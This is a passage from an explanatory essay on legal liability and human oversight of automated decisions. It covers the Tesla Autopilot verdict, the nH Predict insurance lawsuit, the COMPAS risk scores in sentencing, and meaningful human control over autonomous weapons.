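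This may change. The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation for its *Product liability* project on 8 October 2026, which closes on 14 January 2027. It provisionally proposes to count software and AI systems as products and to presume a defect where evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain. It expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and any new law would come after that.

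Until then, English claims against developers mostly rely on negligence. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce as saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Liability depends largely on how autonomous the system was and how much people supervised it or should have. The law firm infers that developers are more likely to be liable for systems that can do more without people.

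That gives developers a reason to add an "approve" button even if it does no good. A developer could then say that its system only made recommendations and that the deployer should have supervised it. But Mandagere also reports the Taskforce's suggestion that the developer of scan-reading software may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and difficult for radiologists to detect. On that view, a developer can't rely on a human check that it has reason to think will fail.

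The Taskforce treats developers of general-purpose models differently from developers of specific applications. A company that sells a tool for reading brain scans can foresee how the tool might hurt a patient. According to Whittaker, a company that makes a general model is unlikely to be liable when somebody else builds a scan reader on it without proper testing.

The Taskforce also says that a user's failure to step in when errors first appeared could count as contributory negligence. A developer could use this defence against a company that ignored obvious faults in its own AI bookkeeping system, but not against a patient whose radiologist ignored obvious faults in an AI system.

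### The directive that the EU dropped

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the Product Liability Directive. It would have covered claims that depend on somebody being at fault. The Future of Life Institute explained that AI systems can make the evidence for such claims difficult or impossible to gather.

The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Once a claimant had proved a defendant's fault, courts would in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. The proposal covered any damage that national law compensates, so it could have helped people with claims for discrimination or financial loss, which the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

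The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive might have done little for people whose cases involved a human in the loop. Its preamble excluded cases where the AI system only provided information or advice and a person assessed the matter before acting. The Commission reasoned that proving causation is no harder than usual when a human act comes between the output and the harm. But if a bank employee approves a refusal without reading it, the employee's approval explains almost nothing, and the applicant still needs to know why the software recommended refusal. The exclusion could have given companies another reason to hire a token reviewer.

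The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025. According to Bauer, no successor is planned.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided responsibility for a crash between an inattentive driver and the maker of the system he was supposed to watch. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026) reports that on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance software, switched on. While he was bending down to pick up a phone, the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

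In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent at fault and McGee 67 per cent. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation, which implies a total loss of about $130 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Tesla appealed, and the case was still before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, in November 2026. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness caused the collision, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). It has also said that McGee had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. A manufacturers' trade association supports Tesla and says the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To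 Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*).

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They say Florida law sets this limit and that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Three times Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation is about $129 million, which would reduce Tesla's total to about $172 million. The states' argument depends on counting only Tesla's share, because the $200 million in punitive damages is well under three times the compensation for the whole loss.

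Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' answer, which is that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash. The plaintiffs' lawyers have also argued that Tesla designed Autopilot for motorways and chose not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere.

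Reaching for a phone at 62 miles an hour is reckless in any car, which strengthens Tesla's case. If McGee would have done it without Autopilot, the software had little to do with the inattention, and Tesla's share of liability should be small. But if McGee looked away only because the car seemed able to drive itself, the inattention was partly an effect of the product, as it may have been in the Uber crash. A maker that relies on an attentive driver therefore has to consider whether its product makes drivers less attentive, and whether it could prevent this by monitoring them better or limiting where the software works.

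The EU's new directive could divide liability for the same crash differently. If a court found Autopilot defective, Tesla would owe the victims full compensation and would have to recover McGee's share from him. But Tesla would probably owe far less overall, because European courts rarely award damages as large as those in the Florida case or use them to punish companies.

Florida lawmakers, by contrast, considered a Senate bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances. The bill stalled in committee in March 2026.

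### Telling users to check for themselves

A developer can also try to make users responsible for catching errors. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Schneier reports that the court rejected the defences that "users can check for themselves" and that they generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

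The defence that users should check the output fails most clearly when the summary is about somebody else. Schneier mentions the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified MacIsaac as a sex offender. Readers who don't check lose little, while MacIsaac is harmed and can't make them check. The defence is more reasonable when the user is a professional who agreed to verify the output and bears the loss. Schneier also leaves open whether the German ruling will stand.

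### Who pays when one of them can't

Suppose a court finds that an overseer, a deployer and a developer together caused a loss of £1,000,000. It holds the overseer 20 per cent responsible, the deployer 50 per cent and the developer 30 per cent. The overseer has no money and no insurance.

Under several-only liability, each party owes only its own share. The victim collects £500,000 from the deployer and £300,000 from the developer, and bears the remaining £200,000 loss. Florida mostly uses this rule, which is why Tesla owed a third of the compensation.

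Under joint liability, each party owes the victim the whole sum, so the victim can collect £1,000,000 from the deployer alone. The deployer can then claim contributions from the others. If the overseer cannot pay, a court can divide the overseer's share between the deployer and the developer. If it does so in proportion to their own shares, which are 5 to 3, the deployer pays another £125,000 and the developer another £75,000.

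If the overseer is the deployer's employee, the deployer is vicariously liable for the overseer's share, so the victim recovers full damages even under several-only liability.

| | Several only | Joint | Several only, overseer employed by deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer pays | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Deployer pays | £500,000 | £625,000 | £700,000 |
| Developer pays | £300,000 | £375,000 | £300,000 |
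| Victim bears | £200,000 | £0 | £0 |

The choice of rule matters more when the deployer is the one that can't pay. Under several-only liability, the victim would get £300,000. Under joint liability, the developer would have to pay the full £1,000,000 despite having only 30 per cent of the responsibility. Companies regard this as unfair, and it may discourage them from selling to small or risky customers. But if the developer doesn't cover the missing share, the loss falls on the victim, the only one of the four who did nothing wrong.

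Contracts can change these results too. A&O Shearman expects them to be the main way of allocating AI liability between companies. If the developer's contract limits what it owes the deployer to £50,000, and the limit covers contribution claims, a deployer that has paid the victim £1,000,000 bears £950,000 of it. The victim isn't a party to that contract and can still sue the developer directly, but may not have a good claim.

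### Proposals for a better division

In "Humans Outside the Loop" (2024), the American legal scholar Charlotte Tschider proposes a regulatory scheme that shifts the focus of liability from the overseer to the humans outside the loop. She points out that these people make choices at every stage of building an AI system, from selecting the data to testing the result, and that contracts limiting liability then distance them from the harm the system causes.

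Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from criminal liability for how the car drives in self-driving mode, according to the think tank interface. The manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead.

The main objection is that a developer often can't control how others use its system. The bank set the target of forty files an hour, and the software company may never have known about it. Making the developer pay for the target's effects would give the bank less reason to change it. The objection is weaker if "outside the loop" includes the deployer's managers, as it should. The objection also helps explain why the British rule suits cars better than banks. A car is either in self-driving mode or not, but an employee may rely on software a little in one case and entirely in the next.

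Another approach is to make each party pay in proportion to the risk it created. The House of Lords did this in *Barker v Corus* (2006), another case about workers with asbestos cancer, for employers that were liable only because they had increased the risk of the disease. But this approach again leaves the victim to bear the share of anyone who can't pay. Parliament reversed the ruling for this type of cancer within three months.

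There is also a problem of measurement. Years of exposure give a rough guide to the risk from asbestos, but risks from software and from its overseers don't simply add up. Suppose a careful developer's system would be wrong 2 per cent of the time and a careless developer's is wrong 5 per cent of the time. A careful overseer catches 40 per cent of the errors and a careless one catches none. Leaving aside any correct results that the overseer wrongly overturns, the rates of harm are:

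| | Careful overseer | Careless overseer |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer** | 1.2% | 2% |
| **Careless developer** | 3% | 5% |

If the developer and the overseer are both careless, the risk is 3.8 percentage points higher than if both are careful. The developer's carelessness alone would add 1.8 points and the overseer's alone 0.8. The remaining 1.2 points, nearly a third of the increase, arise only when both are careless. A court would need some other principle to divide that part, such as equal shares or a greater share for whoever could have prevented the harm more easily.

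Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, offers a way to identify the people who might share liability. He divides the life of an AI system into five layers of human choices:

1. somebody decides what the system should optimise;
2. the developer chooses the data and trains the system;
3. a company decides where and with what safeguards to deploy it;
4. a user gives it a task;
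5. people monitor what it does and respond to harm.

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the choice is attributable to that party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility the party should therefore bear. The more specific the party's intention, the greater its responsibility. In Hilbert's dice analogy, someone who makes a die with the same number on every face has chosen the result, while someone who makes a fair die has chosen only the possible results and their probabilities. The maker of the fair die can still be responsible for not warning people if a particular run of numbers would be dangerous.

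The scheme helps identify choices that an overseer never sees. One of Hilbert's examples is an American healthcare algorithm that used patients' past costs to estimate how much care they needed. It gave Black patients less access to extra care than equally sick white patients. A nurse reviewing individual cases would have had little chance of noticing the cause, which was the choice of what to predict.

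Hilbert says less about how large each share should be and lists this among the gaps that still need legal reform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices. No developer intends a wrongful loan refusal in any ordinary sense, so liability depends mostly on foreseeability, which negligence law already uses. Hilbert also assigns the last layer, monitoring, to users and operators. That could put the blame back on the overseer if there is no evidence about who set the overseer's workload and what the overseer could see.

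Hilbert draws on existing schemes in which companies pay into a common fund. The United States taxes each vaccine dose to compensate people with certain injuries, and roughly 60 per cent of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators must also contribute to pooled insurance. Compulsory insurance for AI would protect victims when an overseer or small deployer can't pay. If a fund also paid without proof of fault, it would compensate patients who were harmed even though everyone took reasonable care.

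The main objection to mandatory insurance is that insurers may not be able to price the risk, and if nobody would sell the required cover, the law would amount to a ban. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) expects AI systems to trigger several kinds of liability in different circumstances, including product liability, vicarious liability and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate any of these. Bauer notes that exclusions for generative AI began appearing in insurance policies in January 2026, and Clyde & Co warns that other policies neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude AI losses.

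Insurance can also make people less careful. In the earlier scan-reading example, harmful errors cost £25 a scan if clinicians catch half of them and £50 if they catch none. If a careful hospital and a careless one pay the same levy, the careful one subsidises the other and has less reason to keep paying for proper reviews. The fund could instead charge each hospital according to how many planted errors its staff catch in regular tests, which would give hospitals a financial reason to measure whether their oversight works.

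## Decisions that must be made by a person

Some philosophers and lawyers think that people should make certain decisions even when software would make fewer mistakes. Courts and legislatures have acted on that view in a few areas, including criminal sentencing and health insurance.

### Arguments for a human decision

According to the argument from respect, institutions owe people recognition as persons when they make serious decisions about them. Only someone who understands what the decision will mean can give that recognition, and software doesn't understand, so a person should decide. The premise about understanding is doubtful, since a speed camera doesn't obviously insult the driver it catches. The argument works better for decisions that condemn someone, such as a criminal conviction, than for decisions that don't, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. A criminal court blames the offender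 on the community's behalf, and it's hard to see how software could blame anybody.

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns bases his case for human judgment on individual justice, which means judging each case on its own merits instead of generalising from earlier cases. A scoring model can only generalise, because it treats all applicants with the same recorded features alike. Adding features makes the comparison group smaller, but the model still generalises from it. A person might notice something that nobody thought to record, such as that the applicant spent a gap in employment caring for a dying parent.

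But people generalise too. A loan officer with a bad feeling about an applicant is usually comparing them with earlier applicants, though less openly. A language model can also read the applicant's letter about the parent and ask a question about it, which older scoring software couldn't do. Binns accepts that individual justice can conflict with consistency, because different officers may give different answers to two applicants with identical files.

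Another argument is that only a person can show mercy. A tenant may admit that the landlord is entitled to evict them and still ask for another month. Showing mercy means choosing not to do what the rule allows, whereas software with built-in exceptions is only following a longer rule. However, officials may be more merciful to people who resemble them or who plead well. Mercy can also come after a decision, so software could still make the first decision if a person had the power to relent.

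The argument from democratic authority is that people who exercise public power should answer to those subject to it. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), add that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be open to judgment. Software could never be a defendant, as a juror could, so this objection would apply even to software that never convicted an innocent person. A legislature can reply that it voted to use the software and that voters can vote it out, but this addresses authorisation, not role reversal. The argument also applies mainly to the state, so it offers little to someone turned down by a private bank.

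### Huq's case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy, the chance to take part and hear reasons, individual treatment, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them justifies such a right. Part of the difficulty is that the official who would decide instead of software may be tired or biased and may make up reasons afterwards.

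Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the people it rates at 70 per cent risk go on to reoffend. Huq uses the phrase more broadly, to deal with due process, privacy and discrimination as well. This right could help a self-employed loan applicant more than a right to a human decision, which might get them an employee who handles forty files an hour. Huq's right might let them demand evidence that the bank had tested the software on self-employed people, and a successful claim could help every other self-employed applicant.

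Somebody has to decide what counts as a good machine decision. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, in a Florida county. Among defendants who didn't reoffend within two years, the tool had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 per cent of white defendants. The developer answered that a given score meant much the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, because an imperfect score generally can't equalise both measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. Deciding which measure to equalise is a political choice, and the case for democratic authority applies to it even if software makes every individual decision.

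Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated machine decision would also be hard for one person to use, since showing that a tool is badly calibrated takes data on thousands of cases. He argues only against a general right to a human decision, so a country could accept his argument about loans and benefits and still insist on human judges in criminal trials, where the arguments about blame and role reversal are strongest.

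### Risk scores in sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores, ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, partly because the developer kept the weights secret and partly because the scores described a group of people rather than him individually.

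The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the defendant's sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that judges may consider risk scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain what else supports the sentence, and the report containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies suggest the scores may misclassify minority offenders.

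The sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Nobody can check this, and the judge may not know whether it is true. The requirement to give other reasons is easy to meet, because even a judge swayed by the score can cite the criminal record and the seriousness of the offence, which are in every file.

Colombia's Constitutional Court used a more practical test in ruling T-323 of 2024. A judge deciding a dispute over an autistic child's medical costs had put questions to ChatGPT and included its answers in the judgment. The court accepted that the judge hadn't handed over the decision, because the judge had reached and justified it before consulting ChatGPT. It also warned that AI can't replace a judge's own reasoning and called for guidelines for the judiciary. A court can record the order of events, for instance by saving a dated draft, which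 is much easier than establishing what the judge would have decided without an AI score. The test doesn't help if the score is already in the file when the judge first opens it.

### Medical denials reserved to clinicians

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use software to review requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

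The law protects patients against wrongful denials but allows software to approve requests. Too many approvals cost the insurer money, whereas too many denials may leave patients without care.

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Federal rules require these plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient. In guidance from February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare said that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but can't end the care on the prediction alone. The word "alone" leaves room for token human review, as "solely" does in Article 22 of the GDPR.

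### The nH Predict lawsuit

A class action against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, concerns predictions made by nH Predict, a tool used by its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with similar earlier patients and estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility. Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke a leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article critical of the insurer in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

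Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) alleges that the tool's "recommendations" in practice dictated when coverage ended, and that the company disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from them. If that is true, the physician's approval was a formality.

The company denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process for a patient already in a nursing facility as follows:

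1. nH Predict estimates the length of stay and the patient's likely needs on leaving.
2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help choose the date for reviewing whether the stay is still necessary.
3. On that date the coordinator collects the patient's records and either extends coverage or refers the case to a medical director. The coordinator can't deny coverage.
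4. The medical director, a licensed physician, applies Medicare's criteria to the patient without relying on nH Predict.

Humana's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) makes a similar defence in a separate lawsuit over the same tool, saying that physicians, not AI, made its denials.

No court has decided which account is right. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, it is the most damaging evidence against the company's account, because the target would have given coordinators a reason to refer patients when the projected days ran out.

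The plaintiffs' other figures are weaker. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company knew the tool had a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this is the share of denials reversed on appeal, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18, and nobody would re-examine the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the remaining denials may be lower. A reversal shows that a denial was wrong, but not that software made it.

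The plaintiffs also cite a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The company began using nH Predict for these plans in July 2019, so the timing is consistent with the tool contributing to the rise. But the rise doesn't show how much nH Predict contributed, because the Senate report also covered other automated tools, and the company says it never used nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

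UnitedHealth's statements are also hard to reconcile. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) records that the company denied "any use" of nH Predict, but the 2026 filing describes coordinators using it to schedule reviews. The company may originally have meant only that it didn't use the tool to decide coverage.

### What the court will decide

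In that 2025 ruling, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces state law on the same subject. Those five would have required the court to judge whether the denials, or the way the company made them, were reasonable. Two contract claims survived because the company had promised in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. For those claims, the court only has to decide whether the company kept that promise.

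The ruling suggests that SB 1120 would do little to help patients like Lokken, because the court held that federal law already governs how Medicare Advantage plans make coverage decisions. The ruling also makes the lawsuit a test of whether patients have a right to a human decision, since the company could lose even if every denial was medically correct.

That right is hard to value in money. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because nH Predict was used. UnitedHealth Group's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026) invokes the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. If that defence succeeds, members might prove that the company broke its promise and still recover little or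 nothing for the premiums.

The case is far from a verdict. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the central allegations and notes that the court hasn't certified a class, which it must do before the plaintiffs can represent other members. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) then extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose new dates, so the trial may start later.

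### Who decided?

According to the company, a physician decided every denial. But the tool could still have affected who lost coverage, because it helped determine when coordinators reviewed each patient. Suppose each review has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly ending coverage. A patient reviewed once before recovery has a 10 per cent chance of losing coverage too early, while a patient reviewed three times has a chance of about 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). This difference could arise even if the physicians were equally careful with both patients and never saw a projection.

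The reported target could matter even more. One per cent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so if the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement. If it applied to a coordinator's average, a coordinator who extended one patient's stay would have to shorten others to compensate. Either way, a patient's coverage would depend on something other than that patient's needs.

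The physicians' workload matters too. UnitedHealth Group says that naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. If each coordinator referred one case a day, each medical director would have about 16 cases a day, or half an hour per case in an eight-hour day. If each coordinator referred five, that would fall to about six minutes. The actual number of referrals isn't public.

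Even a better-calibrated tool couldn't decide coverage, because its prediction is based on how long similar patients stayed, while Medicare coverage depends on whether this patient still needs skilled care every day. If the projection is a median, about half of similar patients stayed longer than projected, even when the tool is working perfectly.

Some of the missing evidence may become available. The company argued that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny coverage. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) rejected that argument and ordered the company to hand over the targets. It also ordered disclosure of documents about the tool's design goals, whether the company meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and reviews by the company's AI Review Board, but not the source code. The order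 didn't decide whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, leaving that question for later in the case.

### Writing a rule that a signature can't satisfy

A rule requiring a physician's signature regulates only the last step of the process. The insurer still chooses which cases reach the physician, when they arrive, what the file contains and how long the physician has to review it. SB 1120 goes further by listing what the clinician must consider, but it sets no minimum review time and doesn't mention performance targets.

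The easiest gap to see is too little time spent on review. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a lawsuit alleging that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, used the PxDx system to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. A minimum time per case would stop that, but a doctor could leave a file open while doing something else, and some cases are simple. A daily limit on cases per physician, with a log of which records the physician opened, would be harder to evade.

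The law could also require reasons specific to the patient. The physician would have to name the facts showing that skilled care is no longer necessary and, if the treating doctor disagrees, explain why that doctor is wrong. The physician should write this before seeing any projection, as the Colombian judge reached a decision before consulting ChatGPT. Because a language model can produce plausible reasons in seconds, the physician should also have to defend the reasons to the treating doctor by phone. The call would give the patient's side a person to address, which is necessary under the argument from mercy.

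A ban on quotas for agreement has to cover everyone who handles the case. UnitedHealth Group has offered documents to show that its medical directors' pay doesn't depend on how many requests they approve or deny. If the ban covered only the person who signs, an insurer with that pay policy could comply and still impose a target on coordinators. The ban would also have to cover targets for average length of stay, or an insurer could use them to enforce the projected length of stay without mentioning it. Insurers do need to find reviewers whose decisions are far out of line, but they can do that by re-examining those reviewers' cases.

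Because so few patients appeal, regulators could also have independent physicians review a random sample of denials. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points, whether a physician or the software really made the decisions.

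## Human control over weapons

The decision to kill someone is an obvious candidate to reserve for people. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have argued for such a rule since the early 2010s under the name "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, wanted people, not computers, to control decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes three worries behind the campaign against autonomous weapons. Machines might fail to tell soldiers from civilians. It might be wrong to let a machine decide who dies, however well it decides. And there might be nobody to hold responsible, as Sparrow argued. By November 2015, nine states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

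The term "meaningful human control" was meant to exclude arrangements that "in the loop" allows, such as a soldier pressing a button whenever a light goes on. But nobody had a detailed account of what made control meaningful, so engineers and lawmakers could not use the term to decide what to build or ban.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it was their own and could respond to reasons. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to run into the street and help an injured person but be unable to act on it, so it would be unfair to blame them for not helping. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the way a person decides, and from this derive two conditions for meaningful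 human control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a weapon destroys a building with no children inside, the result may be acceptable, but the weapon satisfies tracking only if it would have detected any children and held back. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw a comparison with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that identifies fighters by a feature that usually accompanies them has the same fault, and its users may not find out until it encounters a civilian with the same feature.

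The tracing condition requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who knows what the system can do and what effects it may have, and who also realises that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders will take care of the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition is not met because no one person has both kinds of understanding, even though nobody meant any harm and someone knew each relevant fact.

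Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, because the reasons the system tracks can be those of designers or lawmakers. Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee lawful behaviour. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the law of war, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think both conditions are satisfied, because the weapon does what the commander wants.

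Baum and colleagues discuss a stricter view that the system must respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not just those that actually move the person in charge. On that view, the commander's weapon is not under meaningful human control. The stricter view is a better safety standard, but it would be absurd to conclude from it that the commander is less to blame. A test for whether a weapon is under proper control can therefore give a different answer from a test for who is responsible.

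### Twenty seconds per target

Suppose software analyses people's phone records and movements and lists those it classifies as enemy fighters. An officer has 20 seconds to approve or reject each name, and aircraft then attack the people approved. Armies already use software to list targets. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), journalists have reported that the Israeli military used systems called Lavender and The Gospel to identify suspected targets in Gaza.

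Whether having an officer in the loop satisfies tracking depends on which facts could change the outcome. Suppose the list includes a relief worker who often phones fighters to negotiate safe passage for food. The software flags the pattern of calls as suspicious, and the officer's screen shows that pattern and a photograph. In 20 seconds the officer can check that the person is an adult, but probably can't find out why they made the calls. The attack would go ahead whether the person was a fighter or a relief worker, so the arrangement fails tracking on the fact that matters most. Automation bias makes the officer even less likely to reject the target. An army could test for this failure by adding the files of known civilians to the list and counting how many the officer rejects.

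The officer knows that others will hold them responsible but may not know how the software classifies people. The engineers know its error rate but may assume that the officer verifies each name. The commander who set the pace is best placed to know both how often the software is wrong and how little the officer can check. If the commander understands this and accepts responsibility, the arrangement satisfies the tracing condition through the commander, and the officer's approval contributes nothing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control always depends on who holds it and at what level. Here the commander controls whether the army uses the list, while the officer has little control over any name on it.

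The officer may still bear some blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people who work with such systems must check beforehand whether the system will let them do their duty, and that designers must make this possible. Their example is an airline pilot with collision-avoidance software. A junior officer under orders has less freedom to refuse than a pilot.

Even a poor check can save lives. Suppose the list has 1,000 names, of which 100 are wrong, and the officer rejects 20 of the wrong names and 45 of the 900 correct ones. The review spares 20 civilians and lets 45 fighters go. It is worth having if killing a civilian by mistake is more than 2.25 times (45/20) as bad as missing a fighter. The law of war favours the civilian, since Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. But the officer would still approve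 attacks on the other 80 civilians, and the army could say that a human had reviewed every attack.

### The American standard

US policy uses the term "human judgment" rather than "human control". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls the directive arguably the first official reference to human control.

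The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the American think tank CSIS, noted before the latest update, in 2023, that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing where and when to launch a weapon, and then leave it to select and attack targets.

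"Appropriate" is vague for a sensible reason, since a gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs less human involvement than a strike in a city, but the vagueness also makes the standard hard to breach. The detailed requirements in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) are firmer. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the military fields them.

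Weapons exempt from this senior review include supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. C-RAM, the gun whose operator has about half a second to override it, seems to be one of these systems. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

The officer with the list may also fall outside the strictest rules. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, don't need the senior review, and the directive doesn't apply to software that isn't part of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, proposes treating software that selects targets and directs weapons as a weapon system in its own right. But its definition covers only software that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, so an army could probably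 avoid it by keeping the "approve" button. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, a rule that depends on whether a person acts last gives an organisation a reason to add a token approver.

### Changes in 2026

American policy moved towards greater autonomy in 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop. It warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without providing any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Since the directive doesn't require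 this, the Pentagon could change the practice without breaking its own rule.

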